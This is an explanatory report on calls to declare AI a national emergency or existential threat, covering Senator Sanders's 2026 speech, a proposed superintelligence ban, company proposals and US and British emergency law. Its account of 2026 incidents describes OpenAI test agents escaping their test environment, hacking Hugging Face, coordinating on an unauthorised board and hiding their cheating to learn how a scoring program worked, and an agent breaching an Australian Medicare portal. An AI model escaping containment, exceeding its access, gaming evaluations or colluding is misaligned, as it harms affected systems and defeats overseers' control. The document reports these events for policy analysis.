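# Declaring AI an emergency or an existential threat: what it would do in law and policy

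## Who has called for an AI emergency, and what they asked for

Since 2023, politicians, researchers and campaigners have asked governments to treat AI as an emergency, or to recognise it formally as a threat to national security or human survival. Governments declare emergencies to gain powers they normally lack, such as directing companies or restricting trade. Most people who call AI an emergency are not asking for those powers, and their requests range from a line in a national security strategy to a worldwide ban on the most capable systems. The most recent prominent call came on 2 December 2026, when Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the United States Senate that "AI is a national emergency".

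NDTV Profit reprinted the remarks as Sanders posted them that day. He listed the possible loss of many millions of jobs, threats to privacy, harm to children's emotional well-being and damage to democratic institutions. His greatest concern was that AI could become smarter than people, escape their control and end the human species. That last danger is an existential threat in the strict sense, meaning one that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Politicians also use the phrase loosely for almost any grave danger.

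Much of the speech consisted of other people's warnings. Sanders quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, who puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20 percent. He also quoted Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if AI stays on its most rapid trajectory. Both estimates are personal judgements. Sanders also said, without giving a source, that "most scientists" believe AI could overtake human intelligence in the very near future.

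He also appealed to public opinion. According to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, a Gallup poll found that 70 percent of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, and voters in the November midterm elections passed 46 of 47 local measures to restrict such building. Those figures measure attitudes to nearby data centres rather than views on human extinction. Giella also reports a more relevant Politico poll, which found that about two in three Americans see at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

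Sanders wanted a law. He asked Congress to pass legislation that pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human abilities across most kinds of mental work. A subheading in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* has him calling on Donald Trump to act, but the passages that the magazine quotes are all about what Congress must do. (One of them includes the words "Mr. President", which is how senators address whoever is presiding over the chamber. That may be where the mistake came from.)

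The speech triggered no emergency powers and did not change any AI company's legal duties. The Senate held no vote after the speech, and Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act.

### Four acts that share one word

People who demand that a government "declare AI an emergency" may mean any of four acts, and they often switch between them.

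A symbolic declaration is a speech, motion or resolution that calls something an emergency but activates no legal powers. Any politician can make one alone, as Sanders did, and a parliament or town council can make one by vote.

The campaign group ControlAI wants the British government to state formally that superintelligence threatens national security. Such a statement, called a threat recognition, might appear in a security strategy or in a risk register, the list of dangers a state prepares for. Lawmakers can demand a recognition, but only the government can issue it. If it did, officials might plan and spend differently, but ministers would gain no new power to give orders to AI companies.

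A legal declaration by an authorised official or body activates emergency powers that a legislature has already written into law. In the United States, that official is the president. In 2023, an article in The New Republic urged President Joe Biden to make such a declaration about AI.

An incident power is a standing legal power that lets an official named in a statute give orders once a defined event has happened, without a general emergency declaration. Sanders described one in his speech, though he didn't use the term, when he said that every state would shut down a restaurant whose food made customers sick. Health departments do this under everyday law. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which was new in Congress in July 2026, proposes a power of this kind for AI.

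### From a one-sentence warning to "This is an emergency"

The earliest calls were for attention and restraint. In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. That May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it. The signatories did not ask for any particular law or power.

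The same year, The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argued that a president could reasonably declare a national emergency over AI at once, "if only to determine when" a pause should take effect. It said the signatories of the March letter had written to the wrong people. When Albert Einstein warned in 1939 that Nazi Germany might build an atomic bomb, he wrote to President Franklin D. Roosevelt rather than asking private industry to regulate itself. The article also cited a 5 percent probability, taken from The Economist, that AI would exterminate humanity, and noted that airlines would ground whole fleets at such odds.

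Under the proposal, the president would use an executive order to place non-voting, government-paid directors on the boards of OpenAI, DeepMind and their competitors. These directors could read every internal document on AI development and would report regularly on risks to national security. The president would pass their reports to Congress. The order would lapse after a year unless the government renewed it.

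The article's legal argument is looser. It misdates the National Emergencies Act to 1974 (Congress passed it in 1976) and relies mostly on an inherent presidential power to defend the country. It closes by suggesting that in a true emergency a president could disregard the Supreme Court, as Abraham Lincoln defied Chief Justice Taney in 1861. None of the later calls described here goes that far or includes a request for a legal declaration.

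In 2024, *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI*, a report commissioned by the US government, warned that AI could in the worst case pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". According to a digest of TIME's coverage by OODA Loop, a website on security and technology, its three authors worked for more than a year and spoke with over 200 government employees, experts and staff of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models. The report recommended that Congress make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. A new federal agency would set the limit, perhaps just above the level that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, its best model at the time. Commissioning the report did not mean that the government agreed with it or recognized AI as a threat.

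ControlAI has focused on getting superintelligence formally considered a threat to national and global security. More than 125 British lawmakers had backed its campaign by July 2026, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, leads the effort, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari has endorsed it. Berger told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition, "guardrails", and serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, since the country depends entirely on American and Chinese models. So at least one leading supporter wants Britain to build more AI while treating the most powerful kind as a security threat. The two aims are compatible, but they would compete for the same ministers' time, and formal recognition would not determine what the guardrails would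 be.

The group's Canadian campaign asks for more than its British one. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* describes superintelligent AI as systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. It asks Canada to make protection from superintelligence a national security priority and to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit its development. It lists nine MPs and four senators as supporters. They include Liberals and Conservatives, and one MP signed for all Bloc Québécois MPs. Like the British campaign, the Canadian one asks the government for a policy, and nobody in it has asked for emergency powers.

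In the second week of September 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said, "This is an emergency." He was responding to warnings from two Anthropic researchers. Jacob Coxon had resigned and said that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger had agreed in public and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. Casar wanted Congress to hold hearings and pass the superintelligence ban that he and Sanders had announced the week before, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. In the same report, JB Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen said that the United States had only voluntary protections and no agency capable of investigating a serious AI incident.

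### The incidents of 2026

By then there had been serious incidents to investigate. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* that over a thousand agents took part, looking for answers to an assignment, and tried to hide their cheating and coordination. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave a more careful account. METR counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack, and judged that their main aim was to work out how the test's scoring program operated.

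Accounts also differ on how long OpenAI took to notice. Ahmed wrote that the agent had been outside its test area for a week. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said nearly two weeks. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and the company's discovery to 20 July. By any of these timelines, Hugging Face found the intruder before OpenAI did, which is probably the most uncomfortable fact for anyone relying on developers to police themselves.

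In the second incident, which Australia's prime minister disclosed in September, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In his speech, Sanders called this a hack of "the nation's healthcare system" and the first known case of a rogue AI system breaching a sovereign government. He did not say what the agent did once inside, and a hack of the healthcare system suggests something broader than the breach of a portal.

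Both cases are limited examples of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. They support the claim that developers cannot yet contain their agents reliably, but the claim that AI could cause extinction rests on forecasts about much stronger systems. Sanders also mentioned the disruptions to air travel, banking and a classified government network in the weeks before he spoke, and a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there were more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. AI-assisted attacks usually have a human behind them, so they are a different problem from an agent that escapes a test, but Sanders did not distinguish between the two in his speech.

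### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, citing the Hugging Face attack. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes what the bill would do.

Nobody could develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, which the sponsors define as any system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

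"Match or exceed" is a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence. Read literally, it covers a system that only equals people across many tasks, and some developers think they are close to that or already there. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, the common name for roughly human-level AI. The sponsors' press release instead uses "surpass", which would cover fewer systems. Whether the ban would take existing products off the market may depend on which wording applies and on how a regulator reads "a broad range".

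Besides the permanent ban, the proposal includes a temporary pause on "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The summary gives no threshold for "advanced", whereas the 2024 report proposed one based on computing power.

The regulator would be a cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers. It would monitor frontier AI systems at every stage of their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command or conduct unauthorised cyberattacks. If anyone built a superintelligence, the agency would supervise its destruction.

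Individuals who broke or evaded the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

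Congress bans products, founds departments and sets prison terms by ordinary statute, so it could pass this bill without an emergency. Calling AI an emergency also does not advance it. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and Gioino found that it had not moved since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the next Congress, in which Democrats will hold both chambers.

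He will be in a better position then, though not a commanding one. Gioino expects him to return as chair of the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, which would let him call hearings. But the bill went to a different committee this time and may well go there again. To become law, it would also need a majority in the House, in practice 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

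### What the companies proposed

Two days before the speech, two of the companies that the bill would restrain published proposals of their own.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called for federal legislation with five elements: requirements to assess risks, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Recursive self-improvement means an AI system building better versions of itself without human guidance. Amodei wants the federal law mainly to set minimum standards, so that states could impose stricter rules in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But he rejected the Sanders bill's central demand, calling a stop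 or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic also took some steps alone. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. It had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

Public accounts soon overstated the delay. Sanders told the Senate that Anthropic was delaying its latest model "because of its fears that it will escape human control", and Common Dreams (2026), reporting the speech, wrote that the company was halting development of its most advanced models. According to Lotz, Amodei wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (the work of making a model behave as its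 developers intend). Amodei said that no security incident prompted the decision. Sanders had some basis for his version, since alignment bears on control, but Common Dreams had no basis for writing that development was being halted.

OpenAI published two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that these limits could move as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means a better model. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it had ten equally likely options.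 For the first threshold, OpenAI would ask mainly whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. That position is consistent with Sanders's speech, but the two disagree about whether the limit should be permanent and who should set it. Sanders and Casar want a fixed prohibition in criminal law, while OpenAI proposes a limit that can change, under standards that developers work out together, with society deciding how far to go. Neither company asked for a declaration of emergency.

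Opponents of a declaration, a pause or both include the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, which has published objections to the emergency approach. Amodei opposes a pause but campaigns for regulation, and OpenAI considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Axios mentions critics who regard talk of an AI apocalypse as another form of hype for the industry and would rather governments dealt with the harm AI does to people now.

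## What United States emergency law would let a president do about AI

A president could make the emergency declaration that Sanders could not, with little more than a signature. Using it against an AI company would be much harder, because the declaration only lets the president use powers that other laws already grant. Between 1934 and 1988, Congress wrote the laws that come closest to covering AI.

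In the United States, the president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress, so a president worried about AI would have to find a statute that applies. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, contrasts this in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025) with the many national constitutions that give a head of state vast authority in an emergency, sometimes including the power to suspend rights.

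### How an emergency starts and ends

The National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976 gives the president alone the power to declare a national emergency. The Act does not define "national emergency" or set a test that events must meet. The president signs a proclamation or executive order, sends it to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal. The declaration requires no vote or waiting period.

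Before anyone can use an emergency power, though, the president has to name the provisions of law that he or his officials will act under, either in the declaration or in a later published order. If a president proclaimed an AI emergency and named no statute, the proclamation would have no legal effect.

In April 2025, the Brennan Center counted 137 statutory powers that may become available when a president declares an emergency, and 13 more that become available when Congress declares one. (The figure of 123, which still circulates, comes from an older count.) Most of these powers need not relate to the crisis at hand. In an article reposted by Hot Air (2018), Goitein gave the example of a president who declares an emergency over a nationwide crop blight and could then activate a law for requisitioning private ships. The number of powers is therefore weak evidence that any of them suits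 AI.

A national emergency ends after a year unless the president notifies Congress in the 90 days before the anniversary that it will continue. Presidents routinely renew these emergencies, according to the Brennan Center. In 2023, a House subcommittee held a hearing titled *Never-Ending Emergencies* to review the National Emergencies Act.

Congress can end an emergency early, but it has much less power to do so than the National Emergencies Act gave it in 1976. The original Act let the two chambers end an emergency with a resolution that the president didn't have to sign. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot change anyone's legal rights or duties that way. Congress amended the Act two years later to require a joint resolution, which goes to the president like any bill. The president who declared the emergency can veto the resolution, as Donald Trump did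 in 2019 with his emergency at the southern border. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. Congress was able to end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023 because President Biden signed the joint resolution.

The Act makes it easy to force a vote on ending an emergency. A committee has 15 days to report a resolution, and the full chamber then has three days to vote on it. Once Democrats take over both chambers in January, they could use this procedure against any emergency Trump declares. They could probably pass a resolution, but they will be well short of the 67 senators needed to override a veto.

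Congress would normally have to pass a bill to declare an emergency over AI and so open the 13 extra powers. A president who didn't want to declare an emergency could veto that bill too.

### IEEPA: foreign threats and foreign property

Presidents invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 in most of their emergency declarations. It applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that has its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The president must declare an emergency over that particular threat and may not use the act's powers for any other purpose.

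Once those conditions hold, IEEPA gives the president strong powers. *Supreme Court Decides Learning Resources, Inc., et al., v. Trump* (2026), the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary of the case on Trump's tariffs, lists powers including to "investigate", "regulate", "direct and compel" and "prevent or prohibit". These apply to property in which a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest", and to transactions involving it. Anyone who wilfully breaks an IEEPA order risks up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders bill.

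A president could use IEEPA to bar an American AI company from importing chips, renting computing power to Chinese firms, or taking money from named foreign investors. He could also demand records of its foreign dealings and freeze a payment while officials investigated. He could not use IEEPA to regulate what the company does at home with its own property and staff, because that conduct lacks the foreign connection the statute requires.

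The requirement of a foreign threat makes emergency law harder to use against loss of control, because the danger may come from American AI. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face from a test environment that an American company had built. A president could more easily describe a foreign threat if he was worried about spies stealing model weights or about a rival state's AI programme, but these are better reasons to protect American AI development, and perhaps to speed it up, than to stop it.

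IEEPA also bars the president from stopping the import or export of "information or informational materials", "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Congress added this exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994. The statute's examples include films, compact discs, artworks and news feeds. In 2020 two federal district judges relied on the exemption to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, because its users were exchanging such materials.

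A chatbot's answers to a customer abroad look much like informational material. Model weights are harder to classify. They are information in the sense that they are numbers in a file, but nobody reads them, and they work more like a machine than a film. The exemption also doesn't cover some exports that the government controls to prevent the spread of weapons or terrorism. A president who wanted to keep weights in the country would probably rely on ordinary export controls, which don't require declaring an emergency.

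### The Defense Production Act: orders and information

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 applies directly to domestic companies. Most of it requires no declared emergency, so a president can start using it on AI without calling AI an emergency or an existential threat.

On 4 December 2026 the Defense Production Act (DPA) was in force, but a sunset clause was due to end most of it on 11 December unless Congress renewed it. The DPA lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has extended it for short periods since. The latest extension is in the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, which began as a bill on trade with Africa, as the Congressional Record's *AGOA Extension Act* shows. The draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the DPA's expiry from 30 September to 11 December. Trump signed the extension on 2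 September according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), or 3 September according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026), which lists defence production among the programmes extended. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that his administration turned to the DPA in October to raise fuel output.

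Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president require a company to accept a contract and perform it ahead of its other work if he "deems [it] necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Officials call this a priority order or rated order. Such an order might require an AI company to test a government system for security flaws before serving other customers, or to give a federal agency first claim on its computing power. The government pays for what it orders. The statute excludes employment contracts, so the president couldn't use it to make an engineer stay in her job, and Commerce Department rules let a company turn down an order for a service it doesn't perform.

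Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities". This power provides the best legal argument for using the DPA to restrain AI companies, because allocation can mean taking something away from one use to give it to another. Commerce Department rules allow directives that require a company to stop making an item or to leave particular facilities unused. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market.

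The Act's power to gather information is less dramatic but probably more useful. Under section 705, the president may obtain reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as far as necessary to administer the Act or study what American industry can do for national defence. Biden used this power in 2023 to make developers report large training runs. A president could use it again to find out who plans to train what, how well they guard the weights, and the results of their safety tests. It does not allow him to stop a training run because of what he learns. The power continues for two years after the rest of the Act expires.

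In *The End of the AI Binary* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, argued that no president has a legal basis for compulsory vetting of AI models, because Congress did not have it in mind when it passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) and related emergency laws. He was writing in May, when the administration was considering a federal review of models before release. His argument is persuasive against a permanent licensing system. It is less decisive against a narrow order about one company's computing capacity in a real crisis, because Congress included "facilities" in the DPA's allocation power and left the president to judge the need.

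At present, declaring an emergency would mostly give the president more financial freedom. Title III of the DPA lets the government support industry through loans, purchases and subsidies. The president must normally notify Congress before making loans that together exceed $50 million, but he can waive that requirement during a declared emergency. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, would also restrict Title I priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The bill had no Senate companion in August and will lapse in January. If the next Congress passes a similar bill, a president who wants to give priority orders to AI companies may have to declare an emergency first.

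If the DPA lapses again on 11 December, agencies won't be able to issue new rated contracts, though they can arguably still place orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few sections that have no expiry date. One allows competing companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. This could help AI developers who wanted to slow down together more than anything a declaration would make available, since competitors who agree to limit their output normally risk prosecution. The section cannot bind a company that refuses to join.

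### Section 706 and the Stafford Act

The power to take over domestic communications is one of the more alarming on the Brennan Center's list of emergency powers. It comes from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which sets different rules for radio and wire communications.

The president may close a radio station or have a government department run it after proclaiming a "public peril or disaster or other national emergency". To use the powers over wire communication, he must proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". AI companies depend on fibre-optic cable, which counts as wire communication, so an ordinary emergency declaration about AI would not give him those powers.

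After proclaiming a threat of war, the president could close "any facility or station for wire communication" or put it under government control, paying the owners fair compensation. He could probably cut a data centre's outside connections. That would stop customers from using the models hosted there and might trap an escaped agent, if it hadn't already copied itself elsewhere. It would also disrupt training runs spread across several sites. A run within one building could continue, because the statute covers communication but not computation. No court has decided whether a data centre is itself a facility for wire communication.

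The Stafford Act of 1988 governs federal help after disasters and works separately from the NEA. A governor usually has to ask for help first, but the president may act alone where the federal government has the main responsibility. The Act covers two kinds of event. An "emergency" is any occasion when the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". A "major disaster", which brings far more money, is a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion.

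An AI-assisted attack that blacked out a region could count as an emergency under the Stafford Act. To be a major disaster, it would also have to cause something like a fire or an explosion. In either case, the president could send federal staff, equipment and money to help the people affected, but the Act gives him no power to order the AI company responsible to do anything. He also could not use it to pay for preventing a disaster that is only forecast to come from future systems, unless he read the Act's phrase "avert the threat" very broadly.

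### What the courts have refused to allow

A president who found no suitable statute might claim that the Constitution lets him protect the country anyway. President Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, during the Korean War. To prevent a strike that he thought would leave the army short of weapons, he ordered his commerce secretary to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (the steel seizure case). The national emergency he had declared in December 1950 was still in force, but it didn't help him because no statute allowed the seizure.

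Congress had given Truman a procedure for requisitioning property in the original Defense Production Act, but he chose not to use it. His successors can't use it, because Congress let the requisition title expire in 1953, along with those on wages and prices, labour disputes and credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the steel case has become the standard guide to presidential power. Jackson wrote that the president is strongest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when he acts against what Congress wants. If Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" between the two. Frazier puts compulsory AI vetting at the weak end. He points out that Congress has held dozens of hearings on AI since 2022 and chosen not to act, and argues that this inaction does not invite the president to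 step in.

Jackson, however, wrote that congressional inertia may sometimes "enable, if not invite" a president to act alone. The evidence of what Congress wanted was also stronger in 1952 than it is for AI. Five years earlier, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents power to seize plants in labour disputes. It has never voted down an AI pause, and the Sanders bill stayed in committee. A president's lawyers could fairly argue that an AI order falls in Jackson's twilight zone, though they would still have to explain where the power came from.

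In the latest ruling on emergency powers, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held on 20 February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise any tariffs, because the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, and had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in response to both. Small businesses and a group of states sued. Two lower courts had already found that IEEPA did not authorise these tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

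The six justices in the majority did not agree on every reason. The binding parts of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion, as identified by The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, rest on the text of the statute. Only two colleagues joined him in applying the major questions doctrine, which requires the government to show clear authorisation from Congress for steps of great economic and political importance. Roberts refused to make an exception for emergencies. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), he suggested that courts should be sceptical when a president relies on an alleged emergency to take over powers that belong to Congress.

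The Court rejected tariffs under IEEPA because the statute has no word for taxing. It does include the word "prohibit", so a ban on importing AI chips is closer to what Congress wrote than a tariff on them would be. But the Court also tends to ask whether Congress would have granted a large power explicitly, which weakens the case for finding a general power over AI research in a 1977 law. When Congress wanted federal control of nuclear technology, it passed the Atomic Energy Act, which explicitly created a licensing system.

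The justices also left Trump's two declarations in place, ruling on what a president may do after declaring an emergency without deciding whether drugs or trade deficits amounted to one. Courts usually avoid that question because the NEA doesn't define an emergency and judges are reluctant to substitute their own view of national security for the president's. Roberts's remark about scepticism may point to a change, but it appears in his discussion of major questions, so it doesn't bind lower courts. A president who declared an AI emergency would probably win any argument over whether the emergency was real, and lawsuits would focus on what he had ordered.

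Some of those lawsuits would invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give the most detailed account of how such claims might go. (Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence.) Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms behind a model as speech, but not its weights. They expect courts to accept a licensing system for releasing models if it has proper procedural safeguards. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend. It would be a "classic prior restraint", an order that stops people from publishing something, and the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable danger.

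Mark and Scher rely partly on a case from the 1990s. The government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court ruled that his source code, the version that people write and read, was speech. The appeal judges also sided with Bernstein about source code, but they expressly left undecided whether object code, the version that machines run, was speech. The court later withdrew their opinion, so it binds nobody. Mark and Scher overstate the ruling when they report that the appeal court denied object code that status, a decision that would be a useful precedent for weights.

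A limit on training runs would not closely resemble censorship, because it would apply to everyone who used more than a certain amount of computing power, whatever their model was meant to express. Companies could still argue that the government was suppressing speech by limiting the tool that produces it, but they would have a stronger claim if the order also stopped them from publishing their methods.

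### Testing a six-month halt

Suppose the president proclaims a national emergency over AI on 5 December 2026. He orders every company in the United States to stop, for six months, any training run that uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold California's 2025 frontier AI law uses to define the models it covers. He cites all four statutes as his authority.

The declaration itself would very likely stand, for the reasons just given. The order to stop training would be in trouble almost at once.

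Under IEEPA, the government's lawyers would need a foreign threat, and they would probably choose foreign spies or a rival state's AI programme. A judge might well ask how stopping AI training in the United States would address either threat. The lawyers would also need property in which a foreign party has an interest. Treasury regulations count indirect interests, so the lawyers might argue that the Japanese group SoftBank, as an investor in OpenAI, has an interest in whatever OpenAI owns. If that argument worked, the president could run nearly any large American company during an emergency, since almost all of them have foreign shareholders. The current Supreme Court is unlikely to accept it. A ban on chip imports would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge. Most advanced AI chips still come from Taiwan, so a six-month ban would delay new data centres, but existing ones could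 continue training models.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) does not require a foreign connection. The president could try to allocate computing facilities away from large training runs, using the kind of directive described in Commerce Department rules. But Congress created the allocation power to move scarce resources to defence work, and a halt would leave the chips idle. He might instead claim the chips for defence, for example to find and repair flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power stations. He would then have to show that the government needed that much computing power, and pay for six months of it. Even if the order succeeded, the DPA's sunset clause would take effect six days later. The maximum penalty for disobeying is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run, though executives might take the prison term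 more seriously.

If the president proclaimed a threat of war, section 706 of the Communications Act would let him disconnect data centres, but that would not stop the work inside them. The Stafford Act would give him no additional power to act. He would otherwise have to rely on his own constitutional authority, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills in 1952, a seizure the Supreme Court struck down.

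A halt could have an effect even if it was unlawful. Trump began imposing tariffs under IEEPA in February 2025 and kept collecting them for about a year while the lawsuits were in court. A six-month halt could expire before the Supreme Court ruled on it, if appeal judges let it continue in the meantime. But judges might stop it sooner. A district judge blocked Truman's steel seizure within three weeks, and the whole episode lasted less than two months. Much would also depend on who sued, because competitors would be in a hurry to challenge the halt, while a company that had already delayed its own training might not be.

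The president could lawfully demand information about planned training runs, buy computing time for defence work, restrict chip imports and encourage companies to agree on a pause among themselves. A mandatory halt would need an Act of Congress. Only an Act could, on secure legal ground, forbid domestic companies to train large models whether or not they have foreign ties, set the compute threshold and let an agency revise it. The Act would also have to provide inspectors, a budget for them and penalties large enough to matter to companies of this size.

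### Governors and state constitutions

Governors have emergency powers under state law that can be broader, within their own states, than the president's. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, includes cyberterrorism among the conditions that can justify a state of emergency, and its governor may then commandeer private property. A governor who tried to stop AI training this way would also face constitutional challenges, and companies could move the work to data centres in other states. Frazier's earlier study, *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024), examines state legislatures, many of which gained authority over emergencies from governors during COVID-19. He found that 35 state constitutions contain versions of a "continuity of government" clause that the federal government promoted at the height of the Cold War. Legislatures have rarely invoked these clauses,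 and no court has decided which events trigger them or what powers they give. The typical clause refers to disasters caused by "enemy attack" and lets the legislature fill vacant offices quickly and keep public services running. It is unclear whether an attack by an AI system with no enemy state behind it would qualify, and Frazier wants states to amend the wording before they need it.

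## What British, Canadian and international law would allow

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers a general power to make temporary law in an emergency, a power American presidents lack. It is broad enough to let ministers stop a company from training a model, but they would first have to show that an emergency had occurred or was about to occur.

### Britain's power to make emergency law

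The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life, damage to property, and disruption of communications, transport, health services or supplies of money, food, water and energy. The cause can be abroad. If an AI agent running on a server in Virginia knocked out the computers of British hospitals, ministers could treat that as an emergency even if no one had intended it.

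The monarch makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them if waiting for the monarch would cause serious delay. An emergency must have occurred, be under way or be "about to occur". The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of the emergency, and they must be needed urgently. The minister must also declare that they are proportionate and compatible with human rights.

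Once those conditions hold, the regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could. They can requisition or destroy property, with or without compensation, prohibit "specified activities" and set aside existing laws. A minister could order Google DeepMind, which is based in London, to halt a training run, or could have a model's weights deleted from a British data centre. The regulations cannot impose military service, forbid strikes or amend the Human Rights Act. Any offence they create can carry at most three months in prison, far less than the maximum under the American IEEPA.

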